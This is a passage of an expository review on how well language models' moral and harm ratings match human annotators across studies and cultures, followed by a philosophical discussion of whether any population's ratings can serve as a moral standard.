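Other critics tested whether the high correlation would hold if the wording changed. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' ratings matched people's less closely after small wording changes altered the meaning of 30 of the scenarios. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, reply that some of the new versions made no sense, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. They wrote 72 variations of their own, changing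 features such as intent and the victim's vulnerability. They then had 727 Americans and four models rate the old and new scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The correlations between the models' ratings and people's were 0.97 to 0.98 for the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 for the new ones.

GPT-5 had the highest overall correlation, at 0.97, but the much less prominent Qwen-3-32B had the lowest mean squared error (the average of the squared differences), at 0.57 compared with 1.00 for GPT-5. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.75 points for Qwen-3-32B and 1 point for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratings matched people's on average, so its overestimates and underestimates must have cancelled out. It was probably too extreme in both directions, like the models in Grizzard's study.

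Dillion, Liu and colleagues also report enough to estimate a noise ceiling. When they repeatedly split the participants into two halves, the halves' average ratings of a scenario differed by 0.23 points on average. The full sample's average is more precise than either half's, so a perfect prediction would miss it by only about half as much, or 0.12 points, which corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.02. The researchers rightly say that a statistically significant difference from people needn't matter in practice, but GPT-5's error was far too large to come from the sampling of participants.

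How the models were asked strongly affected how well they captured disagreement. Many earlier studies asked a model the same question hundreds of times and treated its answers as a simulated population. This was among the worst methods tested here. Asking a model directly for the mean and standard deviation of people's ratings, or for the share of people choosing each option, usually worked better. The models also predicted fairly well how much people would disagree, but their confidence in their own ratings poorly predicted their errors.

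### Which people models resemble

All of those scenarios had American raters or came from English-language research. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, objected to comparing language models with "humans" in general. They took questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes to subjects such as family, religion and politics, and asked one of OpenAI's GPT models each question 1,000 times. They then compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries and territories.

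The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Atari and colleagues also measured the model's similarity to each country's people by correlating its average answers with theirs. This similarity fell as cultural distance from the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries for which they had a distance measure.

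The figure of −0.70 describes how the resemblance changes from country to country, but doesn't show that the model closely resembles Americans. On some dimensions, the model's answers were unlike those of any country. The survey measures broad values and attitudes, so a model whose answers resemble those of Americans might still rate the seriousness of fraud differently.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, against a different survey, which covered family life and gender roles and had representative samples from 32 countries. The survey's organisers published the data after both models' training had ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The researchers asked both models to predict each country's average answers. They also gave Llama the age, sex, religion and other details of 500 people per country and had it predict each person's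 answers.

| | Smallest errors | Largest errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, country averages | United States, Italy, Hungary, Sweden, Germany | Denmark, Taiwan, France, Greece, Japan |
| Llama 3.3, country averages | India, South Africa, United States, Switzerland, Italy | Philippines, France, Finland, Slovenia, Japan |
| Llama 3.3, individuals | Iceland, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | South Africa, Philippines, Thailand, Slovenia, India |

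Both models predicted American averages well, as the earlier study would suggest. But both did badly on France, and Llama did best on India and South Africa, so accuracy didn't simply decline with distance from the West. When Llama predicted individuals instead of averages, India and South Africa were among its worst countries. One reason may be that people there disagree more with each other, which makes individuals harder to predict even if the average is right.

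The correlations with country averages were 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama, far below those for the American moral scenarios. The survey questions are quite different from the scenarios, so the lower correlations don't prove that the models understand other countries less well. But they show that a correlation of 0.95 on one set of items is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

A model can also be tested against standards other than a population's answers. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia compared five older models' answers to the World Values Survey with answers from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries and with human rights principles. A model could come closer to a particular country's answers while moving further from those principles.

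### StereoTales: ten languages and one British panel

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compares people's judgements of how harmful various stereotypes are with those of 23 recent models. The stereotypes came from stories that the same models had written in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as a high income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand. With 79 attributes and 36 situations, each model wrote 2,844 stories per language, for a total of about 650,000 across all models and languages.

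Three language models then extracted each character's other attributes from the stories. The researchers kept pairs of attributes that occurred together significantly more often than expected and had a lift of at least 2, where

lift = share of characters with attribute B among those with attribute A / share with B among all characters.

For example, if 10 per cent of rich characters were Jewish but only 4 per cent of all characters were, the lift would be 2.5. The procedure found 1,580 associations. Some were harmless, such as the one between being a senior and being retired. Others were old prejudices, such as the one between being Jewish and working in finance, which appeared in 12 of the 23 models.

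Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the UK through Prolific to judge which associations were harmful. Each person rated 50 associations from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that the association reinforced a harmful stereotype, which gave about eight ratings per association. The 23 models answered the same question three times for each association.

The average human and model ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.62 and a Pearson correlation of 0.64. Each association had only eight raters, so noise must have lowered these figures, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap from a perfect correlation. If people agreed about as little as they did on offensive comments in POPQUORN, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29, noise would limit the correlation to about 0.87. Alpha would have to be as low as 0.08 for noise to limit it to 0.64.

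On average, the models' ratings were 0.11 points lower than people's, but the difference depended on which attribute the stereotype involved. The models underrated the harm of stereotypes involving age, religion, immigration status, education, income and several other attributes by 0.13 to 0.31 points. They overrated the harm of stereotypes involving gender by 0.12 points and gender alignment by 0.15. Le Jeune and colleagues point out that gender has long been a focus of research on fairness in AI, which may have made the models more cautious about it. Models from American, European and Chinese companies showed a similar pattern once the researchers adjusted for how harsh each model was overall.

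These differences are modest on a five-point scale, and the smallest is barely larger than the models' general leniency. They matter more because the models shared them, so a developer who uses one model to check another's stories for prejudice against poor or badly educated people can't expect the second to flag what the first missed.

The models also disagreed with each other less than people did. They gave the top rating of 5 about a third as often as people did, yet their average ratings were more spread out. This is possible because disagreement among people pulls their averages towards the middle of the scale. The 23 models learned from similar data, so their opinions are not independent. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and is of little use for judging how far the public agrees.

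Using the British panel's ratings for all ten languages allows a model's associations in Hindi and Italian to be compared by one standard. The ratings can show that a model writing in Hindi produces associations that people in the UK find harmful, but not how harmful Hindi speakers find them. About half the harmful associations a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages, and British raters may not recognise a prejudice that is obvious to people who live with it. About 90 per cent of the panel was White, so even in the UK some of the targeted groups had few raters.

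Le Jeune and colleagues treat their counts of harmful associations as lower bounds for this reason. This holds for prejudices the panel missed, but the panel may also have condemned associations that people elsewhere find harmless, so the count for a given language could be too high by local standards. The researchers chose a single country partly because raters with opposing views would have "polarized, high-variance ratings". Separate panels for each language would avoid averaging those views together, and they could rate the existing associations without new stories.

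The panel and the models judged the stereotypes only in English, following the same instructions. The study shows that models produce different stereotypes in different languages, but it does not show whether a model would judge the same stereotype differently in Arabic.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can give the same rating as a person for different reasons, just as two people can. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested for this with 500 items from the ETHICS benchmark. Three annotators, from a pool of five with a broadly Central European background, judged each item, and so did seven models. Each gave a verdict and, for three of the five kinds of item, chose reasons from a list.

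Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of items. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88 per cent, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second measures agreement between individuals rather than with the majority. Pairwise agreement of 88 per cent implies that about 18 per cent of items split the annotators two to one, so annotators matched the majority about 94 per cent of the time on average. That figure is somewhat inflated because the annotators' own votes helped to form the majority, but the models probably still had some room to improve.

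Annotators and models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth refuses because the car is stolen. All three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse as unreasonable. Two of the annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas every model called it morally wrong. Across all the items about excuses, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often (38 per cent), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time.

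When annotators could choose several moral principles, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of principles both sides chose by the number at least one side chose. If one side picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3. For items with a single main reason, they counted how often the two sides agreed.

| Reasons | Between annotators | Between leading models | Between annotators and models |
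|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conduct: principles | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Excuses: principles | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Excuses: main reason | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Justice: main reason | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Machidon and colleagues single out the agreement of 0.24 on excuses as the strongest divergence between people and models. But the annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.27. The consistent shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is better evidence of a difference, although with five annotators it could partly reflect how a few people understood the options.

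The reasons a model gives also may not be what produced its verdict, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher can learn more by changing one detail of a case at a time and comparing how the model's judgements change with how people's do. For example, if the driver had borrowed the car instead of stealing it, the excuse would be just as irrelevant to the toll. A model that accepted the excuse in this version would have agreed with the annotators about the original only by luck.

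### When experts are the reference

The reference group can also consist of experts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compared six models from 2024 and early 2025 with laypeople and professional philosophers. The participants and models analysed moral problems rather than rating severity. They listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would be useful. Nearly 600 people recruited online then compared pairs of answers in each of two experiments.

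The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

chance that A beats B = e<sup>*a*</sup> / (e<sup>*a*</sup> + e<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *a* and *b* are the scores of A and B. They set the laypeople's score at 0. In the first experiment, which used 12 published scenarios, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so it would beat a layperson's answer about 58 per cent of the time. No model did significantly worse than laypeople on any question.

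The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three models now did significantly worse than laypeople at identifying those features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten laypeople in the first experiment, scored −0.35, equivalent to beating them about 41 per cent of the time. Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy scenarios help the model by leaving out irrelevant details. This is plausible, but the judges changed too. Most lived in the United States or Canada in the first experiment and in the UK in the second.

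The philosophers did no better than the laypeople, but Kilov and colleagues had selected the best lay answer to each scenario, which made the laypeople harder to beat. The judges were also laypeople, so the experiment measures which answers the public prefers. These judges may have missed or disliked what an expert would admire.

MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, gives experts more control. Philosophers wrote a list of criteria for analysing each of its moral dilemmas, and an automated judge checks how many of them a model's analysis meets. Even leading models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) attribute much of the shortfall to the test. When they asked three leading models to write their own criteria, the models' lists covered 84 to 89 per cent of what was in the philosophers' lists. Lazar also worked on the study with laypeople and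 philosophers, and their paper doesn't dispute that study's results.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria break MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. After they had these criteria rewritten to be more general, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers.

Making criteria more general makes them easier to meet, though some of the original ones may well have been too narrow. Models also revised the criteria used to judge models, with GPT-5.4 proposing the new wording and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing it. Under the new criteria, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either small models are nearly as good as large ones at this task, or the revised test no longer measures the difference.

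Neither version of the test has a noise ceiling, because no philosopher has written an analysis for the judge to score. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a score of 60 per cent might therefore be below, equal to or above the human level. It would be fairly simple to have a second group of philosophers analyse the same dilemmas without seeing the criteria. Their scores would show how far experts meet each other's standards.

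### What to report

A statement that a model "agrees with human moral judgement at 0.95" leaves out most of what a reader needs. A useful report names the annotator pool, the date of the ratings, the content category, the measure and the noise ceiling. It also gives the exact version of the model and the question the researcher asked it. For an invented study of fraud, the result might read like this:

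In March 2026, 240 UK adults, matched to the population by age, sex and education, each rated 10 of 60 posts about fraud from 0 (not at all serious) to 4 (extremely serious), giving 40 ratings per post. The model rated each post five times. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, against a ceiling of 0.99. They differed from people's by 0.6 points on average and were nearly always harsher. Even a perfect prediction would be off by about 0.13 points. Of the 30 posts that people rated below 2, the model rated 12 at 2 or higher.

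A platform with a cut-off at 2 could see from this that the model would wrongly remove many posts unless someone corrected its ratings first. It could also see that nobody had tested the model on nudity, or against the judgement of anyone outside the UK.

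## Why a population's ratings are not a universal moral standard

Suppose a model reproduces British ratings of fraud exactly, on new posts as well as old ones. It then predicts what British adults find severe. A developer who uses those ratings to decide how a system should treat everyone relies on a further step:

1. People in this population rate the act as severely wrong.
2. Therefore the act is severely wrong.

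David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that writers on morality move from sentences about what *is* to sentences about what *ought* to be without explaining how they got there. Severity ratings can accurately show what a population thinks even if that population is mistaken. To get from the ratings to a claim about what is wrong, a developer has to add a premise such as "whatever this population rates as severely wrong is severely wrong". More ratings can't support that premise, because they only add evidence of what the population thinks.

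In this simple form, the premise also has consequences that hardly anyone would accept. If it held for every country in Pew's survey, abortion would be both wrong, because 93 per cent of Indonesians condemn it, and not wrong, because only 5 per cent of Swedes do. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudiced views of the Roma. Under the premise, those views would be morally correct.

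Philosophers have proposed better versions, which count only the judgements of suitable people in suitable conditions.

### Competent judges and ideal observers

Hume proposed a standard for judging art, rather than morals, in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap is found at the bottom. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, who have sound sense, fine perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and no prejudice.

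Some annotators partly fit this description. A professional moderator has seen thousands of scams and can compare them, while a crowdworker may never have seen one. Prejudice is harder to deal with, because a researcher who screens out prejudiced raters has to decide which views are prejudices, and so makes a moral judgement before collecting any ratings. There is also no independent evidence that could prove the good judges of nudity right.

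Hume also accepted that good critics can differ blamelessly because of temperament or the customs of their time and country. He thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at either age. If good judges differ in the same way about nudity, they have no joint verdict on it.

John Rawls applied a similar idea to ethics in "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951). His competent judges have ordinary intelligence and knowledge of the world, keep an open mind, know their own biases, and can imagine the interests of everyone involved. He left their moral views out of the definition so that a researcher couldn't call people competent for agreeing with her. Even a competent judge's opinion counts only if it meets several conditions that make it a "considered judgement".

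| Rawls's condition | A typical annotation task |
|---|---|
| The judge neither gains nor suffers from the verdict | Usually met, unless pay depends on agreeing with others |
| The case is real and involves a conflict of interests | Real posts may qualify, but invented scenes don't |
| The judge has looked into the facts, and those concerned have had their say | Not met |
| The judge feels certain | Researchers rarely ask |
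| Competent judges at other times and places have agreed | Researchers can check this but seldom do |
| The judge isn't consciously applying a principle | Met by most crowd raters, but not by trained raters |

Meeting the third condition would change the work most. In the pilot for the eight-country survey of harmful content, people rated 66 types of content in about half an hour, which left 27 seconds to answer three questions about each. A pool that met Rawls's conditions would work more like a jury that hears witnesses. Researchers could assemble one for a few dozen important cases, but none of the large datasets described earlier comes close to meeting those conditions.

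Roderick Firth set a much higher standard in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On his account, an act is wrong if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, has no personal stake or passion in the matter, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. No pool of annotators could meet this description, but an experiment could bring some of them closer to it by giving a random half more of the relevant facts. If annotators who are told that patients can die when they stop taking insulin rate a false cure for diabetes 3.7, and the others rate it 2.9, the lower rating is partly due to ignorance of that risk.

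Firth's theory yields a universal standard only if all ideal observers react alike. Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that they might not, because two fully informed people could still differ in upbringing. Later theories that tie value to what people would endorse in good conditions face the same problem. David Lewis proposed in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) that something is a value if we would value it after imagining it as fully as possible, and allowed that the answer might depend on who "we" are. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would converge, and that otherwise there would be no moral facts.

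On these theories, an annotator pool's judgements are therefore evidence of what is right to the extent that its members judge as better-informed and fairer people would. A researcher who treats them as such evidence has to defend both the theory and the claim that the annotators judge this way. Ratings can help support the claim about the annotators, but not the theory.

### What the jury theorem needs

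Condorcet's theorem appears to offer a shortcut, since ordinary people can be right as a group even if each is only slightly reliable. If *n* people (an odd number) answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is

the sum, over every *k* greater than *n*/2, of *C*(*n*, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>,

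where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. With *p* = 0.6, the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time if there are 25 people and 98 per cent if there are 101.

The result depends on independence, which moral opinions often lack because people pick them up from the same parents, schools, religions and newspapers. Suppose people are right 90 per cent of the time on 60 per cent of questions, and right only 15 per cent of the time on the rest, where they share a prejudice. Each person is right 60 per cent of the time overall (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60). The majority of a group of 101 will nearly always be right about the first set and nearly always wrong about the second, so it is also right on about 60 per cent of questions, no better than one person alone.

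The same thing happens with averages. If raters share a bias of *b* points and their individual errors have a standard deviation of *s*, the expected squared error of their mean is

*b*<sup>2</sup> + *s*<sup>2</sup>/*n*.

When *b* and *s* are both 1, one rater is typically off by 1.4 points and the mean of 100 raters by 1.0. Averaging more raters reduces the individual errors but not the shared one.

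Talat and colleagues contrast moral judgement with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The mean guess was very close, and anyone could confirm this by weighing the ox. No instrument measures wrongness, so nobody can measure *b*, or check that *p* is above one half, in the same way.

A defender of the theorem could reply that we know some moral truths, such as that slavery is wrong, and can test a pool on those. This is a reasonable way to expose a bad pool, but the test's answers come from outside the ratings, and a pool that passes on slavery may still share a prejudice about sex. The theorem also assumes that each question has exactly one right answer, which the critics of moral standards deny.

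### What disagreement shows

The best-known argument from disagreement comes from J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes his thesis that values "are not part of the fabric of the world" and asks what an AI system could use as ground truth if people reasonably hold different moral views.

Mackie argued that differences in ways of life explain the variation in moral codes better than faulty perception of moral facts does. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than living that way because they have discovered that monogamy is right. He didn't think that disagreement alone disproves objective values, since scientists disagree too, though usually because their evidence is incomplete.

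Defenders of objective morality reply that many moral disputes have causes other than a difference in basic values. People may disagree about the facts, as when one thinks a medicine works and another thinks it is a fraud. They may be protecting their own interests or reasoning badly. Or they may share a general principle, such as respect for the dead, that requires burial in one place and cremation in another. If all moral disputes had causes like these, informed and impartial people would agree.

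John Doris and Alexandra Plakias tested this reply against psychological evidence in "How to Argue about Disagreement" (2008). One of their cases is research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on honour in the American South. In a field experiment, employers across the United States received a letter from a fictitious job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight after the man publicly humiliated him. Employers in the South and West answered more sympathetically than those in the North. Responses to an applicant who had stolen a car did not differ by region, so the southern employers weren't simply more lenient about crime.

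Doris and Plakias argue that the usual explanations don't account for this. The employers all read the same facts, had no obvious interest in defending the applicant, and showed no sign of being less rational in one region than in another. They also discuss an early study in which Chinese and American participants read about officials who frame an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. Americans were more likely to say the officials had done wrong, while Chinese participants were more likely to hold the potential rioters responsible.

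These cases are evidence that some moral disagreement would remain even if people had the facts, but neither is conclusive. A southern employer may believe that a man who ignores an insult will be attacked again, and a northern one may not. Readers of the riot story may have disagreed about whether a riot would have followed. A stronger test would measure such beliefs and then check whether people who share them still disagree. Even if they did, that wouldn't prove that no answer is correct, since one side might have a blind spot that no amount of information would correct.

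Variation between countries, then, doesn't establish relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on a society's own norms. Even if relativism were true, it wouldn't support a universal standard, because British norms might determine what is wrong in Britain but would have no bearing on what is wrong in Brazil. Even in Britain, the mean of people's private ratings might not match the norm. People can privately tolerate an act and still enforce a rule against it because each thinks the others object to it.

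Agreement doesn't prove truth either. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief held by everyone in one age can look absurd in the next, and give the nineteenth-century defence of slavery as an example. People can also agree because of a shared cause unrelated to truth. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection would have favoured people who thought they should look after their children, whether or not this was morally true. Natural selection might also explain why the study of cooperation found approval of helping kin and no disapproval.

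Agreement is still some evidence. If people with different religions, interests and experiences all condemn an act, none of those influences alone can explain the verdict. Agreement across very different populations is therefore better evidence than agreement among people who grew up in the same country.

### The dispute over Delphi

These questions came up in AI research in 2021, when Delphi, the model trained on the Norm Bank, began producing moral judgements on whatever people typed. It labelled killing a bear to save a child as okay and killing one to please a child as wrong. Its creators called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it described people's moral views without endorsing them.

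Talat and colleagues reply that a system that gives verdicts on new cases is normative, whatever its creators intend. Such a system must give one answer, so it can't represent conflicting opinions the way a survey can. They trace the problem to a shift from measuring moral views in text to generating moral judgements. Their earlier preprint, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, notes that the Delphi paper's list of sample outputs marked in bold those that three of its own authors considered approximately correct.

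The critics are right about Delphi as first released to the public, but their claim about predictive models in general is too broad. Delphi was trained to predict how American crowdworkers would judge an action, but it stated its predictions as moral verdicts, such as "It's rude." The statement "Most American crowdworkers would call this rude" is a prediction that survey data can show to be false. A developer can avoid much of the confusion by naming the population in the output, although people may still treat the prediction as advice.

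A second objection is that ratings can't show whether annotators condemn an act for moral, medical or religious reasons. Delphi's outputs included that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, and that both Mormons and pregnant women should not drink coffee. Talat and colleagues see medical advice and a religious rule mixed in with morality in these answers.

The critics' deepest objection is that people work out what is right through argument, and averaging their judgements ends that argument. Opponents of slavery were once a minority, and a model trained on the majority's views would not have helped them. Talat and colleagues call a norm derived from existing judgements "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone debate or vote. It also makes it unclear who is responsible, because a crowdworker can answer for her own judgement,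 but no one in particular holds the view that a model produces by recombining thousands of them. The critics conclude that greater accuracy wouldn't make such a system safe, and they would rather build in protections that, like seat belts in cars, work without any understanding of ethics.

The Delphi team restated its position in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that predicts the judgements of participants in the United States, mainly educated white crowdworkers. (This is not the Jiang who led the eight-country survey of harmful content.) The researchers say that they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank and that Delphi isn't ready to guide people's decisions. Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time, which supports the claim that it predicts their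 judgements but doesn't show whether the labels are right. The researchers also defend the mixture of rules in the data, citing psychologists who doubt that anyone can draw a coherent line between morality and convention.

Jiang and colleagues take their philosophical basis from Rawls's 1951 paper, which they describe as a proposal to collect many people's judgements of many cases and look for patterns. This description leaves out most of what made the proposal plausible. Rawls wanted competent judges who had studied real cases and heard from those concerned, and he explicitly excluded hypothetical cases. Having whoever took the job judge short phrases such as "ignoring a phone call" fails several of these conditions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that critics question the judges' competence, and reply that such studies reliably describe patterns in people's judgements, but this doesn't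 show that the judges are competent.

Their better reply draws on Rawls's later work. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that ethics requires revising principles to fit firm judgements about cases and revising judgements that conflict with well-supported principles. He called the result reflective equilibrium. On this view, ratings are one input among others, and a well-supported principle can override them.

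Jiang and colleagues tried this in two ways. They first tested Delphi on 8,094 statements that combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group should have every right and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi failed on 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, but on 6.1 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. With the wording "*should* have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Part of this drop may be due to the change in meaning more than to prejudice, since poor people in some places don't have the right in practice.

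They then had crowdworkers check Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from its public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and retrained the model. Failures on the original wording fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. A separate version combined Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It was meant to catch mistakes on questions like whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. Accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on deliberately tricky questions and fell by 2 per cent on the Norm Bank.

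Reflective equilibrium should sometimes produce a small fall like that, because a principle can correct the ratings only by contradicting some of them. But the experiments also support much of the critics' case, because Jiang and colleagues checked whether the crowd's morality was biased by comparing it with a human rights declaration they had chosen themselves.

They had argued that learning from many people's judgements reduces the role of the researchers' own values. It does so for individual verdicts, but the researchers still chose the source datasets, the questions to correct and the ten rules. *Governing AI through character*, a study of the public texts of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "moral compression" for turning varied moral language and disagreement into a portable principle, label or score. It observes that the company's judgements often enter early, through its choice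 of labels and thresholds, where outsiders may not notice them. The data are also slanted. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites a study by Fraser and colleagues in which Delphi's principles matched liberal Western views and ranked autonomy above community and divinity.

### Doing without a correct verdict

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is, and that researchers should speak of "values" instead of "ethics". Speaking of values makes it easier to ask whose values a benchmark measures. But a developer still has to choose some values and may need to defend the choice on moral grounds.

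Snoswell and colleagues reach a less sweeping conclusion after surveying 69 papers, 52 of which compared models' judgements with some reference standard. They accept that extreme cases may have a definite answer, but they think that on most complex questions reasonable people can disagree and no method of combining opinions yields a ground truth. Different methods give different results, and the combined view may be inconsistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 how this can happen. Suppose three annotators all accept that a post is seriously wrong if and only if it misleads people and misleading people in this way is seriously wrong.

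| | The post misleads people | Misleading people in this way is seriously wrong | The post is seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model trained on the bottom row would learn a set of views that no reasonable person holds.

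Snoswell and colleagues would ask a model to be reasonable, as people in a diverse society ask of each other. A reasonable agent gives verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. People can then predict its behaviour and cooperate with it even if they disagree.

Consistency is the easiest of these to test without a reference population. The acceptable range is harder to test because somebody has to set its limits. A range that includes both the usual Indonesian and the usual Swedish view of abortion rules out very little, but narrowing it means taking sides. Snoswell and colleagues suggest testing justifications by breaking moral reasoning into steps and comparing each step with the work of human experts, who then become the reference population. Kilov and colleagues made a similar comparison between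 models and philosophers.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put the gap between *is* and *ought* into notation. Predicting a population's views means estimating

*P*(*j* | *q*, *π*),

the probability that someone in population *π* gives judgement *j* on question *q*. Applying a moral theory *T* means reaching a judgement with a justification that follows from the theory's principles and the relevant features of the case. A model can do either well and the other badly. It might match the public's ratings without a single valid argument, or argue faultlessly from Kant's principles to a conclusion that most people reject.

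Two theories can also start from the same concern and reach opposite verdicts. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while a Kantian refuses to use one person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent. High severity ratings for harm therefore don't show which theory, if either, a model follows.

Kierans and colleagues want experts to build datasets of what each moral theory implies. Researchers could use these to check claims such as "according to utilitarianism, this is wrong", but such a claim can guide only people who accept utilitarianism. Researchers would also have to choose theories and experts instead of a population. The five traditions that Kierans and colleagues name as examples, from consequentialism to contractualism, are all standard in Western philosophy. Nearly all the moral frameworks in the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed were Western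 too.

A group that included researchers from Google DeepMind made a broader proposal in *Nature* in February 2026. The group included Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and the philosopher Joshua May, who discusses the proposal in an article from his university, UAB Reporter (2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter. A model trained on published dilemmas and commentary can perform well by imitation, so the group recommends testing models on new and deliberately difficult cases. It also recommends asking about each case in several wordings and formats, because models sometimes give opposite answers to a multiple-choice question and an open one.

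The tests would also change one detail at a time. Deceiving your spouse is usually wrong but fine when you are planning a surprise party, so a competent model's judgement should change when the party is added. It should stay the same whether the lie was on a Monday or a Tuesday. These examples are easy, but deciding which details are relevant is itself a moral judgement. Whether someone works on a Saturday or a Tuesday matters to an observant Jew but not to most other people. A test that counts any response to the day of the week as an error would mark the observant view as wrong.

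Haas and colleagues treat pluralism as a separate challenge and argue that it calls for a new standard for AI systems deployed around the world. According to UAB Reporter, they think this may take a global effort to develop culturally specific tests of moral competence. This approach would need many reference groups, while most tests have one, which raises the question of who speaks for each culture.

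### Testing coherence alone

The most thorough attempt to avoid human judgements is more recent. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, propose to test only whether a model's decisions form a coherent policy. In their study, nine models act as agents in three situations where they must either take an action or hold back. One monitors a chemical leak, one could sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and one answers questions about a financial company's use of personal data. The researchers wrote each situation in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times. They scored four properties:

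- Stability is high if rewording the case leaves the decision rate unchanged.
- Monotonicity is high if the rate moves in one direction, or not at all, as the stakes rise.
- Decisiveness is high if the model nearly always decides the same way at a given level. It is the average of 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of runs in which the model takes the action, so a 50–50 split scores 0.
- Pareto viability is high if the model picks the option that everyone involved prefers and every authority permits, in extra versions of the case where such an option exists.

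Apart from a correction for chance, monotonicity is the overall change divided by the total movement between levels. If the rates at the five levels are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent, the overall change and the total movement are both 70 points, so the score is 1. If the rates are 20, 60, 30, 80 and 50 per cent, the overall change is 30 points and the total movement is 150, so the score is 0.2. The final score is the fourth root of the product of the four properties, so a model that scores 0 on any property scores 0 overall.

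No model did well in all three situations, and average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. In the worst case, a model's decision rate differed by 99 percentage points between two wordings of the same situation. Decisions that vary this much with wording can't be meaningfully compared with anyone's ratings, so it would help to test for this before comparing models with people. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that three situations are too few to rank the models.

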